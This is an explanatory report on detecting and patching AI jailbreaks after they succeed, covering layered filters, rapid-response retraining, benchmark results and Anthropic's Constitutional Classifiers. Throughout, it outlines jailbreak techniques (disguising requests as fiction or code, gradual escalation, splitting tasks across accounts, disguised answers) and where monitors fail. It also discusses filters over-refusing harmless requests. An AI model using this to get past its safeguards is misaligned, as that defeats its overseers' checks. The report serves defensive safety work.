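# The limits of detecting and patching AI jailbreaks after they succeed

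## Jailbreaks, filters and detection after the answer is delivered

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The safeguards are the training and surrounding software that developers use to try to stop a model from helping with weapons, break-ins to computer networks and other serious harm. Developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any AI model. Developers usually respond by watching for successful jailbreaks, learning from each one and updating the safeguards, much as software companies patch security holes. How well this works depends on whether each safeguard acts before or after the user has the harmful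 text.

Most jailbreaks violate an assumption that a safeguard depends on. If the safeguard assumes that harmful requests look harmful, the attacker disguises the request as fiction or puts it into code. If it checks each message separately, the attacker approaches the subject gradually over a conversation. Kumari (2026), in *Explained*, cites Microsoft's finding that one gradual technique could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. The value of a successful jailbreak to the attacker varies widely. A plain chatbot produces forbidden text, while a model with access to a company's files and tools may take forbidden actions.

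### Why training a model to refuse has not been enough

After its main training, a model has broad abilities but no habit of refusing requests. Developers teach it to refuse in a later stage by showing it examples of requests to decline and rewarding the answers that people or other AI models prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, acknowledges in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that this training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. The model can still produce the dangerous answer, and an attacker needs only to find an input it has not learned to refuse.

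In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two reasons why jailbreaks work, and most later work uses their explanation. The first is that developers train the same model to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can frame a request so that these objectives conflict and the model follows the instructions. The second, which they call mismatched generalization, is that a model's general abilities come from far more data, and more varied data, than its safety training, so it understands languages, codes and styles in which it never learned to refuse. For example, researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing in verse, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026).

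*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extended the second explanation to combinations of techniques. It tested the hypothesis that techniques a model withstands one at a time can succeed together, because the combination falls outside anything in the safety training, and reports that the results support it. This makes it harder to defend a model by working from a list of known techniques, since sixty techniques make 1,770 pairs and more than 34,000 triples.

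More refusal training helps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still answers about one request in twelve. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of over-refusal, where a model patched against many attacks starts to refuse ordinary medical questions.

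### The layers of a deployed system

Since refusals sometimes fail, developers put other checks around the model. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate monitors on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models. The checks are applied to a request in roughly the following order.

The model's own refusal acts before delivery, in the simplest way: if it holds, no harmful answer exists.

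Input filters also act before delivery. A filter, or safeguard classifier, is a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it rates as harmful. An input filter checks the request before the main model starts to write, so it adds little delay, but it can base its decision only on that request. If an attacker splits a task into innocent-looking steps, or spreads the steps over several accounts, no single request looks harmful enough to block.

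Output filters check the model's answer. If the service holds the answer back until the filter has checked all of it, the user sees none of an answer it blocks. If the service shows each word as the model writes it, the filter has to judge unfinished text, and the user keeps whatever appeared before the filter stopped the answer. Output filters can also miss disguised answers, which look innocent without the question. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output filters with one that reads both the question and the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports that this change cut successful attempts by more than half in tests by human attackers.

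Post-hoc detection, which means finding a successful jailbreak only after the answer has reached the user, relies mainly on monitoring stored conversations. Developers can search the logs for patterns that the live filters missed and identify gaps in those filters. This reduces users' privacy, since the developer must keep conversations that users may not want kept.

Account bans also can't take back an answer the user already has, but they do stop that account's next request. Anthropic's threat intelligence team works this way. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to biological misuse, and the company says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The weak points are the volume of traffic a company has to watch and its reluctance to bar legitimate customers. A banned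 user may also come back under another name unless the developer checks identities.

Outside researchers report a jailbreak only after it has succeeded at least once, but that success may be the researcher's own harmless test. If the developer fixes the fault before anyone malicious finds it, the report can still prevent harm. In a July 2026 post on the safeguards of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic announced a channel for such reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) argues that developers cannot find and fix faults at scale without effective channels of this sort. Even with a channel, jailbreaks may go unreported or unfixed. Some people keep the jailbreaks they discover secret so that nobody will close them, and a developer may leave a reported one open. The security firm LayerX told Anthropic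 about a way past Claude's safeguards, and The Spokesman-Review reported that it still worked weeks later. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks.

The layers give more protection together if they fail on different inputs. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks pass both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both layers miss the same attacks. An Anthropic spokesperson told the newspaper that bypassing one layer does not bypass the others. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests otherwise. Anthropic does have evidence for one pair of checks. It found that its text filter and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text, each caught things the other missed.

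### Why some checks run only afterwards

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes updating filters from a handful of detected jailbreaks. It assumes that a developer can recognise a jailbroken answer once the user has it but not while the model is producing it, and gives three possible reasons.

Streaming makes it hard to review an answer before the user sees it. Users expect to read an answer as the model writes it, but a reviewer often needs the whole answer to judge it. The service can withhold the answer until the review is finished, but this makes the user wait.

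Another is the computing power that review requires. A model good enough to judge difficult exchanges needs too much of it to run easily on all of them. Anthropic's first filters increased computation by 23.7%, and the filter that reads both sides of the exchange brought a further 50% increase. Anthropic's newer system reduced the total increase to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more demanding one only on what the first check flags. OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower reviewing model should examine. According to OpenAI's October 2025 technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, the reviewing model sometimes runs asynchronously, so the user does not have to wait for its result.

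Human reviewers may be better than software at deciding ambiguous cases, but they are slow and a company cannot hire enough of them to read everything. It is hard to see how they could check a chatbot's answers before millions of users see them.

The evidence of a jailbreak may also not exist yet when an answer is delivered. When an attacker spreads a task over a week of conversations, each one may be harmless, and the purpose becomes clear only when they are read together. No check on a single answer could have blocked such an attack, however fast or cheap. The cost argument is somewhat weaker than when Peng and colleagues wrote, because screening every exchange has become cheap, but slow human judgement and scattered evidence are still problems.

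### One jailbreak from first success to tested correction

An invented example shows how the layers work over time. In it, a developer has input filters, stored conversations and a small team of reviewers.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An attacker finds a jailbreak that works and receives one forbidden answer. |
| 3 | The attacker starts to use it in earnest and passes it to two friends. |
| 9 | A reviewer of stored conversations detects it. By now the three users hold 40 forbidden answers. |
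| 10 | The developer updates the input filter and bans the three accounts. |
| 11 | Testers try variants of the jailbreak against the new filter. One variant in five still works. |
| 13 | A second update goes live. The testers repeat their attempts, and all of them fail. |

The window of exposure is the time from a jailbreak's first success until an effective correction is in place. Here it is thirteen days. Counting only the one day from detection to the first update would understate it, because that update still let variants through. Nine of the thirteen days passed before anybody at the company knew there was something to correct, so a faster engineering team could have shortened only the last four.

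The length of the window doesn't show how many answers the jailbreak produced or how dangerous they were. Forty answers about picking locks are a nuisance, but on other subjects the single answer on day 0 might be enough to cause serious harm, and the fix on day 13 can't undo it. The developer can still run the updated filter over the stored conversations to check whether a fourth user found the same jailbreak unnoticed. The testers should also send the new filter harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything would pass the day 13 test.

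### How tests measure attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that get past the defence. Anthropic reports a rate of 4.4% for its first generation of filters, or 44 in every 1,000 attempts, against 86% for the unguarded model. A low rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, an attacker with fifteen attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.956¹⁵, or about 49%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a poor technique may fail fifteen times for the same reason. Some tests therefore measure success over a series of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) does this for a related kind of attack, in which instructions are hidden in material that an AI system reads.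 It gives the share of cases in which an attack succeeded within 15 attempts.

The attack success rate also depends on the judge used to decide whether an attack succeeded. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two AI judges from different model families. They agreed closely on when a model had wrongly refused a harmless request but differed substantially on when it had complied with a harmful one, so attack success rates from different judges may not be comparable.

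The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter flags or blocks. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of real traffic. At that rate, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would turn away 5,000 of them. Developers can reduce either false positives or missed dangerous requests by accepting more of the other. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

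A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most or all prohibited requests in a domain. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. By that measure, the nonprofit found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

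A static test uses a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the defence. For Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, experts wrote over 1,010 adversarial prompts and paired each with a harmless one to measure over-refusal. Such a test can be repeated and used to compare models, but its attacks don't adapt to the defence.

An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to beat it. For example, an attacker who discovers that a filter checks only the model's answers might get the model to disguise its answer.

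### What attackers may know

At one extreme, an attacker who downloads an open-weight model has full access to its internals, including its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. They can use the internals to search for inputs that defeat the model's refusals, or they can remove the refusals altogether, which now takes very little effort according to The Spokesman-Review. They also decide whether their copy has filters, logs or bans. Detecting jailbreaks and correcting them afterwards is therefore a defence for models that a developer hosts itself.

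At the other extreme, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Peng and colleagues used six attack strategies in their tests, all of this "black-box" kind. Even here, each attempt gives the attacker some information. Fable 5, for example, notifies users when a filter has blocked their request, which is fair to honest users but also lets an attacker know that the filter caught the attempt.

Many attackers will have partial knowledge of a defence, perhaps from reading about it or practising on a similar system. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that carried over directly to the most capable systems. Fortune (2025) reported concern that attackers would use OpenAI's publicly downloadable safety classifiers to prepare. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute replied that publication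 may cause problems in the short term but leads to stronger defences in the long run, because outside experts can find the faults too. If a defence changes after each attack, attackers can also learn how it changes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew the details of a rapid response system might design attacks around them, and leave the question to further research.

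## The case for responding quickly to each jailbreak that is found

No defence has yet stopped every jailbreak, and even promising ones can fail quickly. Peng and colleagues cite representation rerouting, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins a harmful answer. It made models much harder to jailbreak, but attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release. Image recognition offers a discouraging precedent, since a decade of work and thousands of papers on images altered to fool a classifier produced what the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described as "limited progress". Peng and colleagues therefore propose that developers stop aiming for a perfect defence and instead block each new family of jailbreaks soon after it appears.

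Responding quickly relies on universal jailbreaks being hard to find and easy to copy. One skilled person may spend days on a jailbreak that many others then use, and a single fix can block it for all of them. Anthropic once invited the public to try to get answers about chemical weapons past an early version of its filters. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the filters on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight, and they needed about 50 hours each on average. Retraining a filter on new jailbreaks took the company 30 to 40 minutes. A developer that learns of a jailbreak early can therefore undo a week of an attacker's work with very little computation, although testing and releasing the new filter take longer.

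Responding quickly to jailbreaks could also let developers block fewer harmless requests. A developer that can correct its filter soon after an attack succeeds can start with a more lenient filter and tighten it only where attacks have appeared, instead of having to block every request that might conceal an attack.

### From one jailbreak to a retrained filter

The method begins when a monitor or reviewer finds a successful jailbreak. The developer gives it to a language model, which summarises how it works and then writes a new jailbreak that works the same way but makes a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues, who call this step proliferation, repeated it about 1,000 times for each attack strategy and spread the attempts evenly over a range of harmful requests. Automated red-teaming also uses language models to write attacks that test a system, but its aim is to find attacks nobody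 has seen rather than to produce variants of one that has already worked.

The developer then retrains the filter. Peng and colleagues trained Llama Guard 2, a filter that Meta had released publicly, on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks, including the originals and their variants, and an equal number of harmless requests. The training took little compute because it adjusted only a small set of added weights and went through the data once.

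The last step is to set the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a request. A retrained filter might stop more attacks simply because it blocks more requests of every kind, so the researchers adjusted the threshold until the system refused the same share of requests as before. For instance, if the old filter blocked two harmless requests in a thousand, the new one would have to do the same. Any remaining drop in successful attacks then comes from telling attacks and harmless requests apart more accurately.

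Proliferation often fails to produce the intended attack. In one attempt, the language model was supposed to write a request for a bomb but instead asked for a device to warn a neighbourhood of emergencies. The size of the training set suggests that the researchers kept such failures in it, labelled as attacks. Training on them could teach a filter to flag a style of writing regardless of what the user wants. The harmless examples in the training set would do little to correct this, because they came from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

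### What RapidResponseBench tested

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how well a defence works after it is given a few examples of an attack. The benchmark covers six attack strategies, and the researchers kept a variant of each out of the defences' training.

| Family of attack | How the unseen variant differed |
|---|---|
| A second language model rewrites the request until the target answers | Further disguises in the wording |
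| The request sits inside an unrelated task | A different kind of task |
| The attacker persuades the model to change its own rules | More pressure on the model to comply |
| A long input shows the model many examples of harmful answers | More examples |
| A conversation approaches the subject gradually | Disguised text in the messages |
| The request is in code | A different code |

The researchers ran every strategy against three sets of 100 harmful requests, one to produce training examples, one to test the seen strategies and one to test the variants. The sets did not overlap, so a defence could not do well by memorising forbidden subjects. The variants imitate attackers who adapt, and using them is easier than arranging a contest with real attackers but is a weaker test. To measure refusals, the researchers used requests that automatic tools had screened for inappropriate content, taken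 from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The researchers attacked three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral's Mistral-7B. The same input filter, which barely delays the answer, screened the prompts to each model. The filter blocked the usual form of the strategy that uses many examples every time, so the researchers adjusted the attack to also mislead the filter, which is itself a language model that follows instructions. The strategy still never worked on GPT-4o, and the researchers left that combination out.

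The paper compared the retrained filter with four other ways of learning from the same jailbreaks. In the first, a language model wrote a regular expression (a text-matching rule) for each jailbreak, with up to five attempts to make it catch the jailbreak without catching harmless requests. The second turned each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and trained a simple statistical classifier on the lists. The third, called "few-shot", left the filter unchanged but showed it the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new request. The fourth also left the filter unchanged, and added a safety reminder to the user's request before the main model read it.

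### How much the defences improved

The retrained filter did best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of seen strategies by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) and that of unseen variants by 93.6% (more than 15-fold).

The text-matching rules also reduced the success rate of seen attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they did much worse on the variants. A rule that looks for a particular phrase fails when the attacker drops the phrase. The classifier based on meaning also did much worse on variants. The few-shot defence lost less of its effect on them, and the safety reminder sometimes worked better on variants than on the attacks it was written for. All five defences improved on the original system for both kinds of attack, and they generally did better with more examples.

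Proliferation accounts for much of the retrained filter's advantage. The average attack success rate across seen strategies and variants was 12% when the filter learned from the single example alone and about 1.3% when it learned from the full set of variants. The researchers repeated the single example until the two training sets were equally large, so the difference comes from the variety of the data. Proliferation also roughly halved the success rate against the text-matching rules and the classifier based on meaning, but it barely helped the safety reminder.

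The choice of model for writing the variants mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Moving from the weakest to the strongest cut successful attacks on the retrained filter by about 40%, though some steps up in strength made results worse, and it made little difference to the other defences. A developer does not seem to need its most capable model to write the variants, which makes the method easier to run at scale.

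All five defences refused somewhat more harmless requests than the original system, and the retrained filter had the smallest increase. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may favour the filter, because the harmless requests in its training data came from WildChat, as did those in the test. A developer whose users write differently might see more refusals.

These results date from November 2024, and developers have since replaced the three target models with much more capable ones. The results are still good evidence that a filter can generalise from one example to a family of attacks, but the exact reductions are specific to the models and attacks of that time.

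### Filters that learn from live traffic

A developer has to repeat the correction for as long as attacks keep changing. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a filter becomes outdated, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A filter trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

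The researchers then had a filter label each week's new requests as jailbreaks or harmless, and trained the next version as though those labels were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same result as having people label every request. However, the method depended on having enough human labels at the start. When people had labelled only the first week of requests instead of the first month, the filter missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even at a higher false positive rate of 0.3%.

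A filter can be trained on its own labels in this way if next week's jailbreaks resemble this week's closely enough for it to detect most of them. That is likely in this dataset, because about 3,000 of its jailbreaks come from only 76 distinct prompts on a website where people shared and voted on them. The researchers drew these prompts repeatedly, favouring the popular ones, and attached different harmful requests. This represents people who copy well-known jailbreaks reasonably well, and quick correction should stop them most easily, but it does not represent well someone who writes a new kind of attack and keeps it private. Piet and colleagues also limited the study to single messages written by people, and assumed that attackers did not try to evade the filter.

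The self-taught filter caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that had produced harmful answers from two automated methods absent from the data. Piet and colleagues therefore added a monitor that does not depend on what a jailbreak looks like. When an answer appears harmful, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether a small test model answers those too. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the same new attacks but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, so they suggest using it to alert analysts instead of letting it retrain the filter by itself.

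A system can also look for requests unlike its training data. The filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which is far smaller than Llama Guard, treats a sufficiently unfamiliar request as a possible new jailbreak and updates itself. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, although some attacks took as many as 38. The filter may not learn from harmful requests in ordinary language, because they may not look unfamiliar enough to trigger an update.

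*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches for newly published jailbreak research every week or month, summarises each technique and adds it to the material it consults. This could close some gaps before anyone uses them against the developer, but only those that somebody has published.

The most detailed account of such a system in commercial use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's filter adapts to new jailbreak techniques and new harmful subjects. Sangfor's security team learns of new techniques from customers, its own testers, research papers and online forums. Software also groups live conversations that are far from the training data and sends a group to the team once it contains at least 30 conversations. After the team confirms a threat, language models generate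 and check about 4,000 training examples, which are then used to retrain the filter.

Half of those examples are harmless, which addresses the weakness in proliferation. For each new jailbreak technique, the system rewrites harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones, which trains the filter not to block requests for their style alone. On test data drawn mainly from real traffic, the original filter caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. A fast-response system can therefore correct a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, as well as one that misses harmful ones.

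The system took 16 hours to complete an update, or 24 when the filter needed another stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Each update included about two hours of work by people, who confirmed the threat and prepared examples. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data. Before release, each new filter had to score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. The score falls when a filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

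These figures come from the system's developers, several of whom work at Sangfor or interned there. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not cover attacks that develop over a conversation. It also needs at least 30 examples to start, whereas Peng and colleagues needed one. The 16 hours exclude any time before the attack was noticed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they use

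Anthropic included rapid response in AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These protections are for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the work of Peng and colleagues and describes proliferation as one of the rapid response techniques. The company's policy required it to show that it could correct jailbreaks promptly, and Anthropic cited this research as an important reason for believing that it could.

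The company tested proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack its filters. It split the prompts by date, trained a filter on variants of the earlier ones and tested it on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark's variants in one respect, because people wrote the later attacks during a real effort to break the system. But they were still attacking the old filter, so the test cannot show what they would have tried against the new one.

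Anthropic also found that the share of harmless requests the filter wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of graduate-level biology questions. A test on general conversations could easily miss this increase because most users never ask such questions. The average refusal rate across all traffic might hardly change while biologists find the service noticeably worse. Anthropic expected to reduce the problem by generating more harmless examples from advanced biology, much as Sangfor generates harmless examples in the style of an attack.

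OpenAI describes the same cycle of detection and correction, but its published descriptions don't link it to proliferation. The company monitors its products for suspicious activity related to biology, blocks responses that appear unsafe and sends cases to automated review and, if needed, human review. It may then suspend the account. It also works with testers from the American and British governments, and credits this work with "rapid feedback loops" for fixing the weaknesses they find. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both find and correct jailbreaks, but the evidence for training on generated variants comes mainly from Anthropic and Sangfor.

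### Finding jailbreaks soon enough

Peng and colleagues' case for responding quickly depends on the developer finding a jailbreak before malicious users have done much with it. They expect this to be easier if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use the same strategies as malicious users. The developer can then learn from a hobbyist's harmless experiment about an attack that somebody else might soon attempt. It also helps if attackers try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous.

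Developers can pay for early warnings of jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2025 programme offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons filters, paying more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Someone who earned the top reward with 50 hours of work would make $520 an hour. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic also hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, partly because a high black-market price would suggest that its own rewards are too low.

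Anthropic considers it unlikely that a malicious user will find a powerful universal jailbreak well before the combined efforts of paid testers, hobbyists and people who publish their methods. It adds that few people have a reason to look, because the filters cover a small number of subjects and legitimate users can apply for an exemption. But if few hobbyists have a reason to attack the filters, fewer will find a jailbreak and reveal it, and the developer will depend more on the testers it pays.

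### Correcting them soon enough

Rapid response also depends on the developer being able to act on what it finds. Peng and colleagues call for established procedures and an efficient system for developing, testing and releasing updates. Training is already a small part of the delay. In Anthropic's test, training took 30 to 40 minutes, evaluation took another one or two hours, and release could take days more. The company says that it can often adjust its filters within 1 to 10 days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence and take weeks or months.

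When several jailbreaks are unpatched at once, a developer also has to choose which to fix first. Anthropic considers how widely known each jailbreak is, how good the answers it produces are, how many subjects it covers, how much work a fix would take and how the fix would affect legitimate users. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, developed with partner organisations.

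How quickly a developer must respond to a jailbreak depends on what the attacker needs. Anthropic bases its plan on a person who wants to build a weapon and needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expected a powerful, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. Those days might be of limited use to someone whose next question depends on the result of the last laboratory step, since the jailbreak may have stopped working by then. But they would be ample for someone who could ask everything in one sitting, which Anthropic acknowledges is possible but leaves out of its main analysis. Peng and colleagues also warn that quick correction may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm.

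### Assuming that every success can be detected

RapidResponseBench gives each defence examples of successful jailbreaks and measures how well the defence learns from them. Peng and colleagues assume that developers can find such jailbreaks after they succeed, but the benchmark does not test this. A real developer also has to pick them out of millions of harmless conversations.

Detection does not have to be perfect if many people use the same jailbreak. Suppose a monitor notices each successful use with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. On average, it will first catch the jailbreak on the 50th successful use, and a popular jailbreak may reach that number within hours. One person who needs only 20 answers, however, has about a 67% chance of getting all of them unnoticed (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Piet and colleagues similarly argue that a jailbreak their monitor misses at first will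 probably be caught soon afterwards if its use spreads.

The calculation doesn't hold if the monitor misses every use for the same reason, because further uses then don't make detection more likely. Ming and colleagues saw this when they tested Yang and colleagues' filter on Sangfor's threats. In two of the six cases, one involving false territorial claims and the other dangerous misinformation about physical safety, the requests looked like ordinary conversation. The filter never flagged them as unfamiliar, so it never started an update, however many arrived.

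## The case for blocking the first success

The first complete instructions a jailbreak produces for making a pathogen that spreads from person to person might be enough for an attack, and updating the filter cannot retrieve them from the user or anyone else who has a copy. Those who put prevention first conclude that, for the most serious harms, a defence has to stop a jailbreak the first time it is tried, before the developer has an example to learn from.

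The argument depends on how much worse it is to answer a dangerous request than to refuse a harmless one. Suppose a request has probability p of being dangerous, refusing a harmless request does harm c, and answering a dangerous one does harm H. Refusing is the better choice when pH > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(c + H). If H is a million times c, the filter should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. But nobody can reliably estimate such small chances, and a developer who applied the formula literally might refuse most questions about chemistry.

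Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that someone without expertise would need detailed, reliable answers to most of the many questions involved in making a weapon, and could not tell which answers were wrong. They therefore designed Anthropic's filters mainly to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. In their simplified model, which they call illustrative, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, because their most successful tester got such answers to six questions out of ten. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten independent steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model overstates the protection if an attacker can retry a step or find the missing answer elsewhere, and it does not apply where one answer is enough.

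### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The filters take their name from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbid help with obtaining or purifying restricted substances. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, gives the example that the filters should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. Without rules about permitted subjects, the filters would block many more harmless requests.

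Language models then write the training data. Because this method starts from the rules, the developer can train a filter before anyone attacks, whereas proliferation needs a jailbreak that has already worked. A model without refusal training writes requests on each subject in the rules, along with answers. Other models translate them, paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. The researchers also prompt a model to invent new attacks, and add harmless requests written by contractors. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate the data again.

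Anthropic trained an input filter and an output filter on this data. The input filter learns to block harmful subjects. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, because the output filter might not recognize a harmful answer written in that code.

The output filter checks an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the filter uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the filter stops the answer. To train the filter, the researchers label complete answers and teach it to predict the label from every possible beginning. Later in training, they use the highest estimate so far, because one high estimate is enough to end an answer.

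### The tests of 2025

Anthropic first invited 405 people, through HackerOne, to break a prototype. It explained the design to them and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours over two months. None of their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed because a software error let an answer continue for up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged it, which shows that harmful text can get through even when the filter correctly flags it.

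Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the contest counted only universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on some questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. This matters if one answer can do serious harm, because a defence can pass Anthropic's test while still letting some forbidden answers through. The researchers believe many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Some testers reworded a question until it seemed harmless, and others produced very long answers that scored well because of their length.

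The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial service. Anthropic then trained a more lenient version that needed less computing power and had rules for chemical weapons only. This version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 23.7% to the computing power needed. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was too small to rule out chance. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this version.

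The public challenge of February 2025 came closer to testing both robustness and practicality, because Anthropic meant it to prepare the method for commercial use. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close but had to supply parts of an answer to pass the final question.

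Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it would have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the filters if it found a weakness.

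### The 2026 successor

Anthropic replaced its separate filters with one that reads both sides of an exchange because attackers could scatter a request through harmless material or get the model to disguise its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that such tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that damage the answers less.

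The filter that reads both sides of an exchange dealt with much of this problem but needed more computation. To reduce this, the researchers first used a less demanding filter to select which exchanges the better one should check. They then replaced the less demanding filter with a probe, which adds almost no computation because it calculates a score at each token from numbers the model has already produced while writing.

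One difficulty in training the probe was that two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that paragraph, because one of the two answers is labelled harmful. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

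Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted a breach as high-risk if one jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | High-risk breaches | Computing cost, relative to separate filters | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
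| One filter for both sides | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better filter second | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and filter second | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because there were so few breaches. If the newest version were no better than the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

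Anthropic says the newest version's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's, based on the 0.38% figure from 2025. The new rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% that the researchers measured for separate filters.
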